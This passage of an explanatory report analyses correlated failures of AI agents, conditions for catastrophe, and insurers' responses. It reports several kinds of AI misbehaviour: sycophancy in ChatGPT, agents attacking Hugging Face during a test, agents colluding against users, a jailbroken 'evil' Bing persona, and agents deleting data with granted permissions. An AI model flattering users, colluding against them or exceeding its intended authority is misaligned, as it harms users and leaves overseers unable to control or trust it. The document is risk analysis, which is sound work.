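The harm from these failures depended far more on what the systems controlled than on how many failed. OpenAI's sycophantic model had about 500 million users a week but interrupted no essential service, whereas the loss of 2.5 GW of generation in Spain led to a blackout for more than 50 million people.

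Most of the triggers were ordinary events, such as a software update, a large sale or a badly tightened bolt. Only LiteLLM's users faced a human attacker. An organisation that treats correlated failure purely as a security problem would therefore overlook most of its causes.

Nearly all the failures ended because people could fall back on something the fault hadn't reached. Technicians could start crashed computers in safe mode, OpenAI still had the old version of its model, and Spain's neighbours still had power. Hugging Face's staff could lock out the attacking agents before OpenAI knew the agents were its own.

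The cases differed most in speed. Power plants disconnected within seconds, too fast for anyone to respond. People can also fail to prevent slower harm because they don't recognise it. OpenAI had weeks of warning signs before the Hugging Face attack but didn't realise their significance.

The table can't show how often correlated failures happen, because its eight cases are not a fair sample. They are well documented because they were dramatic or because someone published a detailed account. The table probably under-represents faults that slightly worsen many agents' work for months and faults that engineers fixed within minutes.

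### Five conditions for a catastrophe

The argument that leads from a shared fault to a catastrophe needs five things to be true at once:

1. Shared fault: many agents have the same weakness or depend on the same thing.
2. Common trigger: something sets off the fault in most of them at about the same time.
3. Essential authority: the agents control, or can stop, an essential service such as electricity.
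4. Outrunning: the harm happens before people can step in.
5. Dependent recovery: to repair the damage, people need the failed systems, or skills that they lost when those systems took over the work.

The eight cases meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Case | Shared fault | Common trigger | Essential authority | Outrunning | Dependent recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
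| CrowdStrike | yes | yes | partly | yes | partly |
| ChatGPT's sycophancy | yes | yes | no | partly | no |
| Iberian blackout | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| LiteLLM | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Hugging Face attack | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Virginia data centres | yes | yes | partly | partly | no |
| AI outage | partly | partly | no | no | no |

No case met all five conditions. Some of these ratings are debatable, but changing the close ones wouldn't alter the pattern. The Iberian blackout came closest, and it didn't involve AI agents. Recovery depended partly on the systems that had failed, because power stations needed electricity and working phones to restart. Even so, there was enough outside help to restore the grid by the next morning.

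None of the cases involving language models met the condition of essential authority, which is the main reason they did so little harm. The condition went unmet because of how organisations use agents in 2026, not because of how agents fail. The Hugging Face attack would have been far more serious if the same agents had gained administrator access to a hospital network.

Authority over an essential service can also be indirect. CrowdStrike's software was never meant to control surgery, but it could disrupt surgery by crashing computers that hospitals relied on. Similarly, a hospital could ban agents from clinical decisions and still depend on an agent that manages its computer accounts. A list of each agent's official permissions wouldn't reveal that dependence, so the hospital would have to work out what would stop working if the agent locked everyone out.

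IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) describes a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial in which one of four categories of AI loss is close to dependent recovery. This category, "AI-dependency loss", covers events that AI didn't cause but that last longer or cost more because a company relies on AI and lacks a fallback. A flood or an ordinary power cut could therefore do more damage when many companies rely on agents, even if every agent had been working perfectly beforehand.

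The five conditions aren't strictly necessary either. If agents gave thousands of patients the wrong dose on the same day, the deaths would not depend on how hard the system was to repair. Agents without a shared fault might also fail together. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that failures in a fleet of agents can become correlated just because the agents defer more to each other under stress. The five conditions are best read as describing the most plausible route to a long loss of essential services.

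### Why the probabilities can't simply be multiplied

A catastrophe by this route needs all five conditions. Multiplying their average probabilities almost always gives a tiny result, but this is correct only if the conditions are independent, and several of them are likely to have the same causes.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that over the next ten years there is an 80% chance that organisations adopt agents cautiously and a 20% chance that they adopt them hastily. In the hasty future, organisations are much more likely to give agents authority over essential services, remove approval steps and lay off the staff who could do the work by hand. Suppose also that the five conditions are independent within each future.

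| Condition | Cautious adoption (80% likely) | Hasty adoption (20% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fault | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Common trigger | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Essential authority | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| Outrunning | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| Dependent recovery | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| All five together | 0.01% | 12.1% | 2.4% |

Multiplying the five averages gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 0.3%. The correct answer is 2.4%, more than seven times as high. Nearly all of the risk comes from the hasty future, in which the last three conditions occur together 45% of the time, compared with 0.05% in the cautious future.

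The estimate can also be too high. Suppose regulators let agents control essential services only where the operator keeps trained staff and manual controls, so that recovery depends on the failed systems in 2% of the cases where agents have such authority. If the averages stay the same and the other conditions are independent, the chance of all five falls to 0.03%. The same five averages are therefore compatible with a risk of 0.03% or 2.4%, a 75-fold difference.

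A sound estimate would use conditional probabilities, such as the probability that a trigger arrives given a shared fault, and the probability that the affected agents have essential authority given both. Nobody has the data to estimate these probabilities for AI agents. There is reason to expect the conditions to occur together, though, because a company saves money on staff mainly by giving agents the work those staff used to do. The agents' authority and the company's dependence on them would therefore tend to grow together unless someone required a fallback.

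### Groups of agents and human intervention

In their 2025 report on multi-agent risks, Lewis Hammond and colleagues were as concerned with how agents interact as with the faults they share. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that agents may fail to coordinate, work against each other or collude against their users' interests. Feedback can then amplify the problem, because each agent's behaviour changes the conditions the others respond to.

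Trout and colleagues describe a small real example from early 2023. Users persuaded Microsoft's Bing Chat to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the persona easier to bring out again.

Trout and colleagues agree that feedback of this kind has not caused catastrophic losses, and a sceptic can add that it has so far been brief or fairly harmless. Listing ways agents might fail also doesn't show that any of these failures would interrupt an essential service. But Trout and colleagues estimate that at most 50 people worldwide study these failures full-time, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be in a mature field. The Hugging Face attack showed that feedback among hundreds of agents can do serious harm, though in a test that had removed many of the usual safeguards.

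The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is an assessment of the science backed by more than 30 countries. As Reid and colleagues summarise it, the report states that agent failures are distinctive because people have fewer opportunities to intervene when something goes wrong, and that interactions between agents add further risks. A person reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may have already sent a payment by the time anyone reads about it.

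Circuit breakers, relays and limits on an agent's permissions can still work when people have fewer opportunities to intervene, because they don't wait for a person to decide. But their designers have to anticipate the type of failure, and the designers of Spain's automatic load shedding had mainly prepared for a different type from the one that occurred.

An organisation that deploys agents may also lack the information it needs to choose good safeguards. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's developer may know its flaws but not how customers will use it, and that the customers don't know the flaws. It concludes that supervisors can no longer manage the risk by reviewing decisions afterwards. A thousand companies could therefore each take responsibility for their own agents without any of them knowing about a weakness that all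 the agents share.

### Accidents in complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general reason for pessimism in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought that serious accidents were inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to work out what is happening. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one makes the system more complex.

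Power grids fit Perrow's description of complex, tightly coupled systems well. Operators in Spain stopped an oscillation with measures that raised the voltage, and minutes later the high voltage brought down the grid. Most current uses of agents fit less well because, although the work may be complex, it is loosely coupled. If an agent writes a bad report, hours may pass before anyone uses it, and someone can correct it first. Agents would come closer to Perrow's description if they acted on each other's output immediately and across company boundaries.

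Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, objected that some organisations run dangerous, complex systems for years with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and attributed their safety record to constant training, overlapping checks and a culture in which junior staff can stop an operation. Engineers can also loosen the coupling, for example by releasing updates in stages.

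Companies that use agents probably can't copy these organisations soon. An aircraft carrier's crew practises with equipment that changes slowly, whereas a model provider may replace the model behind an agent several times a year. Trout and colleagues see an advantage in this pace, since developers fix weaknesses quickly and a hidden flaw is less likely to stay in place for decades. But rapid change also makes good results from last year's model weak evidence about this year's. Perrow's theory is more convincing as a warning about where to put agents than as a prediction, because it includes no estimate of how often such accidents happen or how bad they are.

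### Harms that build up slowly

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. In the "decisive" route, one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, causes the catastrophe. In the "accumulative" route, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, gradually weaken society until it collapses after a shock that it would once have survived.

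Kasirzadeh writes about far worse outcomes than a few weeks without electricity, but the reasoning also applies to smaller catastrophes. It suggests looking for a single enormous failure may be a mistake. If a series of modest failures used up a country's reserves and its people's trust in institutions, the failure that finally caused a catastrophe could look no worse than the earlier ones.

However, people usually repair things and learn after a failure. CrowdStrike, American market regulators and several software projects all tightened their safeguards after failures that affected them. Harms accumulate if people repair less than each failure damages. Suppose each failure removes 10% of a society's remaining capacity to cope. If people restore all of it before the next failure, society is as strong after 20 failures as it was before. If they restore only half of each loss, society retains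 about 36% of its original capacity after 20 failures.

With AI agents, the most worrying losses may be ones that nobody notices. People tend to repair damage after a failure, but a hospital can gradually lose the ability to work on paper without any failure to learn from, and the loss becomes apparent only when that ability is needed. This version of the accumulation argument doesn't require earlier accidents, and it is harder to answer by pointing to past repairs.

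### The case for resilience and slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, among the best-known critics of catastrophic forecasts, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that what a model can do in a laboratory matters less than how organisations use it. They expect that use to spread slowly, especially where mistakes can kill, because of regulation, testing and liability. If they are right, AI agents will gain authority over essential systems gradually, with time for people to learn from small failures.

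They therefore recommend resilience, which means limiting the harm from failures and recovering quickly, over trying to keep powerful models in a few trusted hands. Such restrictions could make monocultures worse, because more organisations would have to depend on each of the few companies allowed to offer advanced models.

The evidence from 2026 mostly supports their view of adoption, since firms use agents mainly in offices and software development. Reed and colleagues also note that the law tends to require testing and certification before AI may control physical processes in a regulated activity. Britain's law on self-driving vehicles, for example, includes what amounts to a driving test for the car.

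However, regulators can slow adoption only where they recognise a use as critical. They check medical devices before hospitals can use them, but a general-purpose agent in a hospital's IT department may not need approval. IT-Online's account of the Allianz report describes enormous competitive pressure to deploy AI quickly. Agents could therefore reach essential services through ordinary office software long before anyone trusts them to run a power station.

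Resilience also costs money. A company whose failure would spread to its suppliers and customers bears only some of the harm, so it has too little reason to pay for prevention. Nagaraj and Lee derive this result in a model where the shortfall in resilience grows with the amount of harm that spreads to others. Slow adoption alone therefore wouldn't produce enough resilience, though Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to support it.

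Much of the disagreement is about whether organisations will keep independent ways to run essential services as they give agents more authority. Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger argument about current uses, but Perrow and Kasirzadeh give reasons to doubt that a good record so far will continue if those uses change.

### How insurers divide up correlated losses

How insurers treat correlated failure is another indication of how serious it is, because they lose money if they underestimate it. Insurance pools mostly independent risks, such as house fires in different cities. Accumulation risk is the chance that one event produces claims from many policyholders at once.

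Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, but he thought they couldn't handle thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in a widely used model (aicentral, *The coverage gap*). If 5,000 companies each claimed $1 million, the total would be $5 billion, ten times the $500 million he considered manageable.

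Trout and colleagues divide the sources of accumulation risk into three groups:

| Source | How the losses arise | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single points of failure | many companies depend on one supplier | an outage at a large cloud company, a bad model update, a bug in a widely used application |
| Correlated losses | one outside event affects separate deployments | a court ruling that widens liability, an attack that works on every model |
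| Systemic interactions | agents influence each other or a shared environment | feedback loops, errors that spread between companies |

Single points of failure correspond to what engineers call common causes, and systemic interactions include contagion. Correlated losses include those caused by legal changes, which engineers would not count as failures. If an appeals court ruled that companies are liable for everything their AI agents promise to customers, thousands of policyholders could face claims even though no software had changed. According to Trout and colleagues, unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring part of the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

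They also argue that a fault at one model provider might do less damage than its market share suggests, because each provider offers several families of models, which may fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Both points are reasonable, but the September outage showed that a backup can fail at the same time as the usual provider.

### What insurers have excluded since late 2025

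The insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. Berkley's proposed wording was the broadest and covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet but wanted the option later. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers made similar requests, and state regulators approved more than 80% of them, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

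In January 2026 standard exclusions became available from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes policy wording that most American commercial insurers use. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out the three forms:

| ISO form | Harm from generative AI that the policy no longer covers |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
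| CG 40 48 | personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

Insurers can choose whether to add the forms. Trout and colleagues quote ISO's definition of generative AI, which includes any trained system that can create text or code. That is broad enough to cover agents, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that moves money from a program that draws pictures.

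These exclusions do not necessarily mean that insurers fear a catastrophe, since some of the claims that worry them are individual lawsuits. A solar company in Minnesota, for example, is seeking more than $110 million from Google over a false statement in an AI-generated search summary. An insurer could adopt CG 40 48 just to avoid covering defamation cases like this one.

Cyber insurers would probably receive many of the claims after a mass failure of agents. AI exclusions are not yet common in their policies, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts. A typical policy covers unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program, so a company in Hugging Face's position might well have a valid claim.

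A company whose own agent causes the damage may have a weaker insurance claim. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* explains that most cyber policies require a security event, such as a break-in. If an agent deletes a database using permissions that its owner gave it, there may be no intruder or unauthorised access. Thousands of companies could suffer this kind of loss on the same day and find that their policies don't clearly cover it.

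Insurers also disagree about the right response. Some British insurers have begun to state explicitly that their policies cover AI, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so Doyle has a commercial interest in keeping policies broad. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, also argues against exclusion.

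Limits on what insurers will cover are more direct evidence of concern about accumulation. Some new policies written for AI exclude large outages at model providers. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, and that the largest AI companies would like to buy cover in the billions, which the chief executive of one specialist insurer said doesn't exist.

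Insurers' AI-related claims are still modest. According to IT-Online, Allianz Commercial is tracking such claims worth millions of euros, but AI would not yet rank among its industry's 20 largest causes of loss. Some AI-related losses are probably recorded as ordinary cyber or product claims, so the true total is higher. AI rose from tenth place to second in Allianz's 2026 survey of business risks, but the survey measures worry, which can rise much faster than losses.

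In March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was still in policies that don't mention AI, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers who expected a catastrophe soon would be unlikely to leave so much exposure unpriced, although many may not know they have it. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and a way to promote new products.

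### A modelled loss of $3.5 trillion

Insurers also use "catastrophe" for events much smaller than mass deaths or weeks without essential services. They usually apply the word to losses of hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so CrowdStrike's faulty update would qualify. Their extreme scenarios are more useful for understanding how they think about larger events.

One of the best known comes from the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. Lloyd's (2023) modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system that disrupts business around the world. The scenario doesn't involve a failure of AI agents, but payments are an essential service and many companies share the same systems. The model compares the world's economic output over five years with what it would have been without the attack, at three levels of severity:

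| Severity | Stated probability | Stated frequency | Lost output over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | once in 30 years | $2.2 trillion |
| Severe | 0.50% | once in 200 years | roughly $9 trillion |
| Extreme | 0.12% | once in 1,000 years | $16 trillion |

The $9 trillion figure is not in Lloyd's announcement but can be calculated from the others. The headline loss of $3.5 trillion is an average of the three, weighted by their probabilities, so it is the expected loss if such an attack happens. Lloyd's puts the expected loss at $140 billion after allowing for the high chance that no such attack happens.

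The stated probabilities are hard to reconcile with each other. Lloyd's gives them as the chance of an attack within five years, but a once-in-30-years event has about a 16% chance of happening in five years. A chance of 3.32% is almost exactly one in 30, which suggests that the figures are annual. If so, the expected loss over five years would be nearer $700 billion. Either way, the probabilities rest on experts' assessment of risk factors, because no attack of this kind has happened.

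Even the smallest loss in the scenario is far more than insurers could pay. Businesses worldwide spent nearly $15 billion on cyber insurance in 2025, according to Reuters, so $3.5 trillion equals more than 230 times that year's premiums. But that loss is less than 1% of the world's economic output over five years. Lost output is a poor measure of catastrophe, because it doesn't distinguish between a billion people becoming slightly poorer and a million being unable to buy food.

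A failure of AI agents that stopped the same payments system for the same length of time would presumably do similar economic damage, since shops and banks would face the same disruption. The probabilities would not apply to such a failure, because they reflect attackers who plan to do as much damage as possible, whereas an accidental fault would have to reach the payments system and get past its safeguards by chance.

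Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars over five years. They reach the larger figure partly by comparing such a disaster with cyberattack scenarios. They expect most of the loss to come afterwards, as insurers withdraw cover, companies stop using AI and investors pull out.

They cite the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 as a precedent. Insurers excluded terrorism soon afterwards, which held up construction projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in. But their own figures for those attacks imply a much smaller multiplier. The direct loss of life and property came to about $56 billion in today's money, and the total cost to about $150 billion, or 2.7 times as much. At that ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would lead to a total cost of $270 billion. For the total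 to reach even $3 trillion, it would have to be 30 times the direct damage, about eleven times the 2001 ratio.
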